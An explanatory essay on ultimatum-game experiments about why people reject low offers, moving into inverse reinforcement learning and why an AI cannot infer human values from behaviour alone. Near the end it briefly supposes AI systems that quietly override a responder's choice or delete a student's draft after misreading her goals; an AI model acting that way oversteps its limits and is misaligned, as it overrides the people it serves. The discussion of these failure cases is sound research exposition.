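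The averages rise again if earnings have very little influence on whom players copy. But then minimums mostly drift at random, and simulated populations differ from one another far more than real ones do. Rand and colleagues had also tried small changes and reported results similar to their original ones. The two teams disagree about whether zero is the most common minimum in such simulations.

In another model, responders can benefit from being disposed to reject low offers. Nowak, Page and Sigmund, in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000), gave each simulated player a usual offer and a minimum acceptable offer. As Akdeniz and van Veelen describe the model, a proposer sometimes knows what a responder has accepted before. If she has accepted less than he usually offers, he offers her only the lowest amount he knows she took. Occasionally, a proposer also makes an offer below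 his usual one, by up to a tenth of the sum being divided.

Suppose the usual offer is $4 out of $10 and a proposer offers $3.20 instead. One responder accepts, and another, whose minimum is $4, refuses and loses $3.20. But proposers who learn that the first responder accepted $3.20 now offer her only that, while they still offer the second $4, so the first earns 80 cents less each time she meets one of them. After four such meetings the two responders have earned the same amount, and from the fifth on the one who refused is ahead. Strategies spread when they earn more, so high minimums can become common even though each refusal costs money.

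Akdeniz and van Veelen revised the model so that it no longer depends on a record of past games. In their version, a proposer has a fixed probability of knowing the responder's minimum, regardless of how he learns it. Proposers can also raise their offers to match a high minimum, and how far they are willing to raise them evolves too.

Suppose proposers know a responder's minimum 30 per cent of the time and then offer exactly that amount. If she raises her minimum from $2 to $3, she gains $1 in 30 per cent of her games, or 30 cents per game on average. In the other 70 per cent, proposers don't know her minimum, and she loses $2 whenever one of them offers $2. The higher minimum earns her more as long as fewer than about 21 per cent of those proposers offer $2. In the simulations, average minimums rose as proposers became more likely to know them. Uninformed proposers also offered more, because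 the responder might refuse a low offer.

Following Frank's theory, Akdeniz and van Veelen call this commitment rather than reputation, because proposers might recognise a stubborn responder from her face or manner without knowing her history. They set the probability of recognition themselves, so their model does not explain how recognition evolves. Responders with high minimums want proposers to know their minimums, while those with low minimums want to hide them.

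Another possibility is that people acquired a dislike of inequality in other situations and carry it into the ultimatum game, where it only costs them money. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that most models of those other situations produce altruism or spite instead. They add that a dislike of inequality wouldn't explain why people reject less often when a computer sets the split. Commitment explains this difference, because a willingness to reject can win better offers only from someone who chooses what to offer.

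### Why people reject, and why they came to be like that

These simulated players have no motives, only a minimum offer that each will accept. The models would work equally well whether that minimum came from a quick temper, a belief in equal shares or a plan to get better offers. They can help explain why people tend to reject low offers, but they can't identify what a particular responder wants when she rejects one.

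Rand and colleagues draw the same distinction between a psychological motive, such as a sense of fairness, and the evolutionary explanation for having it. People evolved to feel hungry because eating kept their ancestors alive, but someone who wants a sandwich isn't usually thinking about survival. Similarly, a responder's ancestors may have gained from being known to refuse low offers, while she refuses one because she is furious or thinks that an 8–2 split is wrong. Guala, in *Reciprocity* (2012), describes a common view that emotions and internalised norms bypass strategic thinking and lead people to do things that a selfish, calculating person would avoid. Such a disposition still affects people's choices when their reputation isn't at stake.

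The two questions therefore need different evidence. If people reject offers in complete privacy, that counts against reputation as their motive at that moment, but not against the idea that the disposition to reject evolved because it brought better offers. Likewise, a successful evolutionary model would not show that responders are thinking about their reputations. Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment tests motive more directly, because it changed what a responder could gain at the time by rejecting. People demanded an extra unit when proposers could see their records, which is good evidence that they were concerned about reputation, though some may have felt more insulted by a low offer when others would know they had taken it. The 3 units they demanded without a record need another explanation, even if people evolved to demand them because of reputation.

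## How much a rejection reveals about one person

Responders reject an 8–2 split more often when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, but a particular responder might have rejected it either way. To judge her motive from her rejection, an observer needs to know how common each motive is among people like her, and whether people who reject low offers have anything else in common.

### How common each preference is

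Fehr and Charness conclude in their 2025 review that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and that purely selfish people are a minority. Much of their evidence on the proportions comes from a test that the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer published in 2015. Participants choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one. The unequal split gives them more than another person in some choices and less in others. Nobody has made them an offer that they could reward or punish, so their choices should depend only on what they think of the shares.

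The test sorts people into four types. Selfish people put no value on the other person's money. Altruistic people put a positive value on it, and envious people put a negative value on it. Inequality-averse people value it when they are ahead and want to reduce it when they are behind. The table shows the range of results Fehr and Charness collected from five student groups and from four broad samples of adults in Denmark, Germany and the United States.

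| Type | Students | Broad samples of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious | 2–10% | 8–14% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

Students, the usual participants in ultimatum experiments, are a poor guide to everyone else. Broad samples also differ from one another. The test classed 23 per cent of the Danish adults as inequality-averse and 65 per cent of the German adults. Researchers found similar proportions when they tested the same German panel in 2016 and 2018, but individuals may have changed category between the two tests.

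On this classification, selfish and altruistic people accept $2 out of $10, because neither wants the proposer to lose his $8. Only inequality-averse and envious people might reject it, and together they make up 11 to 22 per cent of the student samples. Yet 57 per cent of the students in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues rejected $2. If the samples are at all comparable, most of the students who rejected it would have shown no wish to reduce anyone else's payoff in a test where nobody had treated them badly. In the experiment by Falk and colleagues, 18 per cent of responders rejected 8–2 when the proposer had no choice, which is much closer to the 11 to 22 per cent, although the corresponding figure in Hamburg was 35 per cent.

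### Are people who reject low offers fair in other games?

According to the theory of strong reciprocity, people tend to reward kindness and punish unkindness even when they gain nothing by it. If both tendencies come from a single preference for fairness, people who reject low offers should also be unusually fair when they have power over others. Toshio Yamagishi's team tested this in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012). The same participants played the ultimatum game, the dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back. Their tendency to reject unfair offers did not correlate with their behavior in the other games, including how much they returned to someone who had trusted them.

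A large survey published in reply found almost no correlation (0.002) between positive and negative reciprocity. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) recruited people who had been extraordinarily altruistic in real life and found that they rejected unfair offers no more often than a comparison group did. People who rated themselves as more altruistic did reject more, but the extraordinary altruists hadn't rated themselves any higher than the comparison group.

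Yamagishi's team questioned participants after the games and concluded from their answers that people reject unfair offers to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them. Someone who rejects a $2 share for this reason may not care about fairness itself, and might happily take the $8 share.

A correlation near zero could mean that people who reject offers are much like everyone else, or that they are a mixture of very different people. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) found a mixture in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*. Participants responded to ultimatum offers and also divided money as dictators, with €20 at stake in each game. Interviewers visited 754 adults at home, a representative sample of a city's population, and 623 first-year university students took part in a laboratory. The analysis concerned people who would refuse any offer below an equal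 split, who made up 45 per cent of the city sample and 19 per cent of the students.

| As dictators, people who refused every unequal offer | City | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gave half | 70% | 72% |
| Gave something, but less than half | 13% | 13% |
| Gave nothing | 17% | 15% |

In both samples, the dictators who gave something but less than half were the least likely to reject unequal offers. The most generous and the least generous people both rejected more. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the data, so it can be near zero when the pattern is U-shaped. This may partly explain why the 2012 experiments found no relationship.

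Brañas-Garza and colleagues go too far in treating the rejection of unequal offers by someone who gives nothing as an unequivocal sign of competitive spite, meaning a wish to be ahead of the other player. Someone could make the same two choices because she sees nothing wrong with keeping money from a stranger but will pay to hurt one who has treated her badly. The people in the table were also unusually strict. Accepting €8 out of €20 is worth 8 − 4α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, so refusing it takes an α above 2, which only a tenth of people have in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution. Refusing may have been easier because the experimenters paid only one participant in ten, so turning down €8 cost about 80 cents on average.

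Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, separated the two kinds of people with a different game. An observer watches a dictator divide money with someone else and can pay to reduce the dictator's earnings by four times what the observer spends. Of 453 adults from the suburbs of Tokyo, 263 rejected at least one ultimatum offer of a third or less. As a group, they were no more generous or cooperative than the others in seven other games. But the 144 who also paid to punish stingy dictators were about a third of a standard deviation more prosocial than average, and the 119 who did not were less prosocial than average by about the same amount.

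Yamagishi and colleagues call these 119 people spiteful punishers. In a questionnaire, they were more pleased than the other 144 at the idea of exploiting a cooperative partner, which supports the label. However, a person who retaliates only on her own behalf would also reject low offers and ignore what a dictator does to someone else. Brain scans showed that the left caudate nucleus, part of the brain's reward system, was slightly larger in the spiteful group. The researchers infer that these people enjoy making an unfair proposer suffer, but concede that they have no direct evidence linking the region's size to its activity during punishment.

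In the Utrecht experiment, prosocial responders rejected 46 per cent of unfair ultimatum offers, while individualistic responders rejected 27 per cent. Buskens and colleagues note that this conflicts with the 2012 result but do not explain why.

Even if the Utrecht figures hold everywhere, a single rejection is weak evidence that someone is prosocial. If half of all responders are prosocial, the prosocial share is 46 / (46 + 27), or 63 per cent, among those who reject a given unfair offer, and 54 / (54 + 73), or 43 per cent, among those who accept it. Seeing one rejection should therefore move an observer from even odds to about 1.7 to one.

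The Utrecht test measures how much people care about what someone else gets when they divide money, and Fehr and Charness point out that tests of this kind can't identify inequality aversion. Altruistic and inequality-averse people may both score as prosocial because they share when they are ahead. But when the $2 offer would leave them behind, an altruistic person accepts it, while an inequality-averse person may reject it. Whether prosocial people reject more than others may therefore depend on how many of each type are in the sample. This doesn't explain why the Utrecht and Tokyo results disagree, though. Students include more altruists and fewer inequality-averse people than other adults do, so the link between being prosocial and rejecting should have been weaker among the Utrecht students than among the Tokyo adults.

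### Does a person's dislike of inequality carry over to other games?

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested whether the inequality aversion a person shows in one game predicts what she does in another. They recruited 72 people at Royal Holloway. Each played four games once and learned the results only at the end. The researchers excluded 11 people whose answers did not give a single threshold.

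The researchers calculated a person's α from the smallest ultimatum offer she would accept. To measure β, her dislike of being ahead, they asked her to choose between £20 for herself with nothing for another player and an equal payment to both. The equal payment ranged from nothing to £20 each. Taking the £20 is worth 20 − 20β to her. If she is indifferent between that and £12 each, then 20 − 20β = 12, and her β is 0.4.

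These numbers can be used to predict choices in the other games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which the players moved in turn. If the first player cooperates, the second can cooperate too, and each gets £14, or she can defect, and she gets £17 while the first player gets £7. Defecting puts her £10 ahead, so it is worth 17 − 10β to her, compared with 14 for cooperating. She should therefore cooperate if her β is above 0.3, as it would be for a person with a β of 0.4.

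Inequality aversion predicted the behaviour of the whole group reasonably well but often failed for individuals. For example, suppose the theory predicts which four people in a group of ten will cooperate. If four people do cooperate, but only one or two of them were on the predicted list, the theory is right about the group and little better than chance about its members. In one case, Blanco and colleagues found that the theory instead had some success with individuals but matched the group poorly.

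Blanco and colleagues suggest that the theory captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person. The correlations may be weak partly because people sometimes choose erratically and each person played each game only once. But people are fairly consistent when they play variants of a single game. Blanco and colleagues cite an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which most participants chose as if they each followed a single ranking of outcomes across several dictator games. Consistency within one type of game is easy to mistake for a general trait.

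Estimates from other experiments also depend on the game. Fehr and Charness report a 2022 analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Jacopo Pozzi of 297 estimates of α and β from 41 articles. The average α was 0.27 in dictator games and 0.73 in strategic games, where players respond to one another. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with an α of 0.27 accepts any offer above about $1.74 out of $10, while one with an α of 0.73 accepts only offers above about $2.96. The formula therefore predicts that the average person will accept $2 if the estimate comes from dictator games, but reject it if the estimate comes from strategic games.

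Fehr and Charness say that players in strategic games are more likely to see each other as opponents. That would also explain why β, which makes people share when they are ahead, was lower in those games, at 0.21 compared with 0.39. The formula has no term for retaliation, so it counts a rejection meant to get back at the proposer as a dislike of inequality. An α estimated from a responder's rejections is then likely to overstate how much she would mind an unequal split that nobody had imposed on her.

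### Preferences that people pick up from others

Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, found that a responder's preferences can change within one experiment, whereas people who infer preferences from many choices usually assume that they stay the same. The researchers recruited 200 Americans online, who first answered ultimatum offers ranging from about 10 to 90 per cent of the sum. The participants then answered 100 offers on behalf of another player, the Teacher, and learned after each one whether the Teacher would have accepted it. Finally, they answered offers for themselves again.

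The experimenters set the Teacher's answers in advance. For half of the participants, the Teacher usually rejected offers of less than half and accepted the rest. For the others, the Teacher also tended to reject offers of more than half, which few people do, because it means giving up the larger share.

Participants who had answered for the stricter Teacher became more willing to reject offers that gave them a large share. Their rejection rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70 per cent, and by 15 points more for offers of 90 per cent. They also came to rate such offers about one point less fair on a seven-point scale.

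In a second experiment with another 200 people, the Teacher gave no feedback on the most extreme offers. Participants who saw the stricter Teacher turn down offers of 70 per cent still became more likely to refuse offers of 90 per cent themselves, and the increase was 12 points larger than in the other group. They had evidently formed a general idea of what the Teacher wanted rather than just memorising an answer for each offer. A model in which participants gradually estimate the Teacher's α and β also fitted their choices better than models in which they learn a separate answer for each kind of offer.

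Participants could learn from the Teacher's fairness ratings of many offers as well as from the rejections. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether participants attributed a different motive to the Teacher, such as retaliation. They do acknowledge that the more lenient Teacher may have taught participants to accept large shares, which would account for some of the difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment on low offers, a Teacher who answered at random had little effect on what participants rejected.

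The final offers came straight after the lessons, so the experiment didn't test whether the change lasted. It would be a mistake to treat a change that fades by the next day as one of a person's values, but if the change lasts, her earlier choices are no longer good evidence of what she values. In either case, her rejections may partly reflect whose decisions she recently watched.

### Why a different situation helps more than a repeat

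An example with invented numbers shows how much an observer can learn from one rejection. Suppose a responder rejects an offer of $2 out of $10, and the observer considers four possible motives: a wish for fair shares, reciprocity, anger and concern for reputation. The observer first gives each a probability of 25 per cent.

The observer revises these probabilities using Bayes' rule. He multiplies each one by the chance that a person with that motive would reject the offer, then divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent. If people with any of the four motives are equally likely to reject $2 in the ordinary game, every probability shrinks by the same factor and the division restores it to 25 per cent. A hundred more rejections of the same offer would still leave each probability at 25 per cent, although the observer could then predict the next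 rejection with confidence.

The responder might also reject an 8–2 split when the proposer had no choice. She is most likely to do this if she wants fair shares and least likely if she only wants to punish unkindness.

| Motive | Before | Chance of rejecting when the proposer had no choice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair shares | 25% | 50% | 56% |
| Reciprocity | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Anger | 25% | 25% | 28% |
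| Reputation | 25% | 10% | 11% |

For fair shares, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The four products add up to 0.225, so fair shares accounts for 0.125 / 0.225, or about 56 per cent. The observer learns more from this one rejection than from a hundred in the ordinary game, because here the motives predict different answers.

If she accepts the split instead, the probabilities become 16 per cent for fair shares, 31 for reciprocity, 24 for anger and 29 for reputation. Her acceptance makes the fair-shares motive less likely but barely helps distinguish between the other three, since people with any of those motives would usually accept.

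The result also depends on how likely the observer thought each motive was before the rejection. If he started with 10 per cent for fair shares and 30 per cent for each of the other motives, the same rejection raises the probability of fair shares to 29 per cent, and anger becomes the most likely motive at 44 per cent. Since inequality aversion is several times as common in some groups as in others, the same rejection can justify different conclusions about a student and a middle-aged German.

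Adding a delay can narrow the possibilities further. Starting again from the table, suppose the responder gets a new 8–2 split that the proposer couldn't avoid, and has to wait a day before answering. The wait gives her time to calm down, so say an angry person's chance of rejecting falls from 25 to 5 per cent, while the other chances stay the same. If she rejects again, the probability that her motive is fair shares rises from 56 to 91 per cent.

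That figure assumes that, for any given motive, her second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she rejected both times because she always turns down small shares, whatever the reason for them, the second rejection adds much less. The observer also never considered that she might have misunderstood the game or felt that taking the $2 was beneath her, so the 91 per cent shouldn't be read as the chance that she cares about fair shares. No one has measured the chances in the middle column. To do that, researchers would need to identify people's motives by some other means and then see how often each group rejects.

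## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

Engineers who build an AI to learn what people want by watching what they do have no measurements of how often each motive leads to each choice, so they make an assumption about how people choose. The AI's conclusions then depend on that assumption as well as on the behaviour, and observing more behaviour cannot prove the assumption right.

### How reward inference works

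In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and learns to behave in ways that score well. Reward inference works backwards from a person's choices. The AI uses a human model, an assumption about how her goals produce her choices, to search for the reward function that would make those choices most likely. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended the algorithms for modelling how humans and animals learn and for giving a machine a goal that would make it behave well in a particular task.

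The simplest human model holds that people always choose what they want most, but then a single slip refutes it. Most researchers allow for noise. In their model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β*u*), where *u* is how much she wants it and β is how reliably she picks what she wants:

P(option) = exp(β × *u* of that option) / (sum of exp(β × *u*) over all her options)

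This is the general form of the formula Akdeniz and van Veelen used to predict what selfish responders would do, with β in place of λ. An AI uses it in reverse, to infer what people want from what they do.

If β is 1 and the responder is offered $2 out of $10, accepting is worth 2 and rejecting is worth 0 if she cares only about money, so she rejects with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or 12 per cent. If she has Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality with an α of 1, accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4, and she rejects with probability 98 per cent. An AI that initially considered these two descriptions equally likely would give the second a probability of 89 per cent after one rejection.

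That looks like progress, but the AI considered only two descriptions. Others fit just as well:

| What she wants | β | Accepting is worth, compared with rejecting | Chance that she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and equal shares (α = 1) | 1 | −4 | 98% |
| Money and payback (*Y* = 1/2), when the proposer could have offered $5 | 1 | −4 | 98% |
| Only money, but she tends to pick the worse option | −2 | +2 | 98% |

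The second row uses Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula, in which payback adds 12*Y* = 6 to the value of rejecting. Her choice is consistent with the third row, which looks absurd. Researchers exclude that row by requiring β to be positive, because they think people are at least somewhat good at getting what they want.

### Goals and the way a person pursues them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The AI has to infer both from the behaviour alone. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner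 that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward function.

Suppose a responder always rejects offers below $4 out of $10 and always accepts the rest. Here are three people who would do that.

- The first loves fairness and is perfectly rational. With an α of 1, she is better off rejecting $3 and accepting $4.
- The second wants only money but makes a systematic mistake. She is convinced that refusing a low offer will bring a better one.
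- The third has no goals at all. She has a fixed habit of saying no below $4 and yes otherwise, and nothing that happens is better or worse for her.

A helper should look for equal splits for the first and explain the rules to the second. The third has no interests for a helper to serve.

More data can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The observer in the previous example could learn a lot by changing the game because he had already decided how often a person with each motive would reject in the new game, which fixed the planner in advance. If the planner is unknown too, a new game only adds more behaviour for it to account for. The second woman's mistake might or might not disappear when the proposer has no choice.

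Whatever an AI does on her behalf, its worst-case loss is at least half the greatest possible loss, because some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes it that large.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the same result, compares the problem with two physical theories that make identical predictions, so a physicist can use either. Similarly, an AI that only had to forecast the responder's next answer could use any account of her values that predicted it correctly. But the choice of account would matter if the AI had to decide whether she should get the $2.

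### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations of the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work for inferring values from behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation that specifies both can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Describing the woman with the fixed habit takes very little more than that minimum, because it requires only the behaviour and a statement that she wants nothing. Describing a woman who always wants to do exactly what she is doing, and always succeeds, also takes very little more.

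A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how strong each bias is and when it appears. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each bid was due to bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the realistic explanation is probably longer than the empty ones. They argue for this conclusion but call it a conjecture, whereas the claim about the empty explanations is a theorem.

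More alarmingly, they also show that reversing the sign of every reward in any explanation, and having the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. The explanation that a responder loves fairness and pursues it well is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the responder hates fairness and always fails to avoid it.

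These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but they would have to know the correct explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this did not rule out the empty explanations.

Nobody would take a goalless responder seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann's point is that people need more than behaviour to rule one out. People often agree when they judge one another's goals, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. An AI needs such assumptions too, and can't get them from behaviour alone. The absurd explanations are easy to exclude by hand, but that doesn't show whether a woman who rejected $2 in a temper was doing what she wanted or making a mistake. People's shared assumptions don't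 settle questions like that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

If an AI has a sensible and nearly correct model of humans, one might hope that its conclusions will also be nearly correct.

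Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard model can tolerate. The model in which people always choose the best option tolerates none. The noisy-choice model still identifies the best course of action for a person if she takes the best action more often than any other, even if her choice probabilities don't follow the model's formula. But to rank every possible course of action correctly, the model can be wrong only about β.

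The first condition is reasonable for most choices but not for an angry responder. If she usually rejects $2 and usually regrets it, her most frequent choice isn't the one she thinks best, and the AI will wrongly conclude that she is better off with nothing than with $2.

Errors about how much a person cares about the future can do more damage. Suppose a responder can refuse $2 today to raise her offers from $2 to $4 in each of two later games, and she values a dollar in the next game at γ dollars now. Refusing costs her $2 and gains her 2γ + 2γ² dollars. A purely selfish responder would refuse if γ were 0.65, because the gain would be about $2.15, but accept if γ were 0.6, because the gain would be $1.92. An AI that assumes people always take the better option would therefore explain the same refusal by self-interest if it believed γ was 0.65, but would have to look for another motive if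 it believed γ was 0.6.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between the true and the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all courses of action alike. If the AI's value for the discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, there is no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two functions are almost unrelated. The same is true if the AI is slightly wrong about how the person's actions affect the world.

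Behaviour can't reveal rewards that cancel out. Suppose the AI assumes that a person's discount factor, γ, is 0.95. It could conclude that she gains 95 million points for entering some situation and loses 100 million for leaving it one step later. Discounted at 0.95, the loss is worth 95 million, so the two cancel and her behaviour gives no evidence against them. If her real γ is 0.96, the loss is worth 96 million, and the difference of a million points could outweigh everything she does care about.

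Few sensible programs would attribute rewards like these to anyone. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern what an AI can guarantee, not how often it will go wrong. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting which reward functions an AI considers might avoid some of the problems. However, the remaining reward functions must still include one that captures the person's true goals.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too found a bad case. When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, a bias that is tiny overall but falls on exactly the actions the AI happens to observe can produce a very large error. They consider such a bias contrived, and proved that under two conditions the error stays in proportion:

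average squared error in the inferred goals ≤ (2/*c*) × average error of the human model

Halving the error in the human model then halves the upper limit on the error in the inferred goals. The number *c* is larger when a change in the person's goals has a larger effect on her choices.

One condition is that exactly one set of goals fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, means roughly that as a goal gets stronger, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because she has come to like chocolate even more. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze that breaks this rule, where moving up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not in between.

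They also tested the idea with ten people who played a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. The AI had to infer each pad's location from how people flew, and its guesses improved steadily as its model of the player changed from a near-perfect pilot to one who flew more like these people.

In their later synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that more than one reward function fits the data in most real cases, and that nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds. They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank everything in opposite orders.

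For the ultimatum game, the first objection matters most. If an AI already knows that a responder dislikes inequality and only has to estimate α, the hopeful result may well apply, because the chance of a rejection rises steadily with α. But the result doesn't help the AI decide whether she dislikes inequality or wants payback, since both motives can fit her answers perfectly. Locating a landing pad is like estimating α, because the players' purpose was never in doubt.

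The AI may get no warning that its model of the person is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the calculation still gives a well-defined reward function when the model is wrong, but that this function need not be the person's own.

### Mistaking the options a person had

Every version of the formula sums over the options the person could have chosen, and an AI may be wrong about what those options were. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she never noticed a cheaper packet with more in it. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

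In one study, simulated people chose routes through small grids with patches of lava, while a robot with a mistaken list of possible routes tried to infer what they wanted. Most of the mistakes did no harm. The worst results came when the list included a better route that the person couldn't take and left out some that she could. The average loss in those cases was about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 or less for two similar kinds of mistake, and one loss reached almost 25. A person who picks the best of her real options may appear to have picked the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then infers the opposite of what she wants.

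An 8–2 offer can mislead an AI in this way. Suppose a proposer could choose only between 8–2 and 10–0, but the AI thinks he could choose between 8–2 and 5–5. The AI initially treats two possible aims as equally likely and uses the noisy-choice formula with β = 1.

| The proposer's aim | Probability given his real options (8–2 or 10–0) | Probability given the AI's list (8–2 or 5–5) |
|---|---|---|
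| To give the responder as much as possible | 88% | 5% |
| To keep as much as possible | 12% | 95% |

The proposer made the most generous offer he could, but the AI is almost certain that he is greedy. Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few. If the AI had listed all three splits, it would have assigned a 28 per cent probability to his being generous, which is still wrong but with less confidence.

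To understand the responder, the AI needs to know both players' options. The proposer's alternatives strongly affect whether people reject 8–2. If the AI wrongly believes that the proposer's only alternative was 10–0, it will see nothing to retaliate against and will attribute her rejection to a dislike of unequal shares. Similarly, if it wrongly thinks she could have reduced the proposer's share to $2 and kept her own, it will interpret her rejection as a wish to leave him with nothing, even at her own expense, when she might have much preferred the milder punishment had it been available.

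### Choosing against one's own welfare

The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether even correctly identifying the goals behind a person's choice would show what is good for her. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, he attacked the habit of treating whatever a person chooses as what makes her better off. If economists define her interests by her choices, any consistent person appears to pursue her own interests, whether she is an egoist, a saint or a revolutionary.

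Sen separated two ways of caring about others. Sympathy is when someone else's suffering upsets you, so helping them also makes you feel better. Commitment is when their suffering doesn't make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and will sacrifice some of your own welfare to stop it. This is different from the strategic commitment that Frank described.

He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. But the first boy is angry, so he probably would have taken the small apple out of politeness or principle, and his choice would not have shown which apple was better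 for him.

A responder in the ultimatum game may reject a $2 offer on principle. She would be slightly better off with the $2, and the proposer's $8 doesn't bother her, but she thinks it is wrong to go along with such a split. To predict her choice, reward inference must assign a higher reward to rejecting the offer than to accepting it. An AI that treats this reward as a measure of her welfare will wrongly conclude that an unequal split makes her miserable and try to spare her the distress. An AI that notices she would be better off with the money, and quietly arranges for her to get it, would override something she values.

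Sen's remedy was to use more than one ranking of outcomes for each person. A person might have one ranking for her own welfare and another for what she chooses, and she could also rank these rankings by which preferences she would rather have. This comes close to the distinction between a motive and a value that a person would endorse on reflection, but choices alone show only the ranking she acted on.

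### What researchers have added to behaviour

One response to these problems is to include known human weaknesses in the model of the person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, begin with a person who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model could predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values. Their program allows for false beliefs and for temptation, the tendency to overvalue what is available immediately. A simple way to represent temptation is to divide a reward by one plus the delay in days. $100 now is then worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person prefers to wait for the larger sum.

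In one example from Evans and colleagues, a woman goes on three outings and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A program that ignored temptation would infer that she prefers doughnuts. Their program, which allowed for temptation, gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, because her routes made more sense if she had set out for the café and given in on the way. When the researchers showed similar routes to 120 people, the explanations participants rated highest also involved temptation.

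A program like this could treat anger as a passing influence on responders, but its designer would have to decide in advance that anger distorts what people want rather than expressing it. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, a ten-minute wait made responders more willing to accept low offers. They may have calmed down, or they may have talked themselves out of a principle. A designer who treats the answers after the wait as the true ones is assuming that the responders calmed down.

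Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show how an AI can misread a person's values if its designer assumes the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. An AI that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

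They therefore tried to learn people's biases from data. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either she is close to rational or the AI knows what she wants in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how she plans, and the AI used it to infer her goals in the other tasks. They tested this on simulated people with various biases. It worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that this lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained.

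Better networks could reduce that loss, but the assumption about similar tasks would remain. An experimenter could offer a responder $2 or nothing, with no other player involved. It is safe to say that she wants the $2, so if she nearly always takes it, she isn't simply careless. But this doesn't show how well she chooses when someone has insulted her, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

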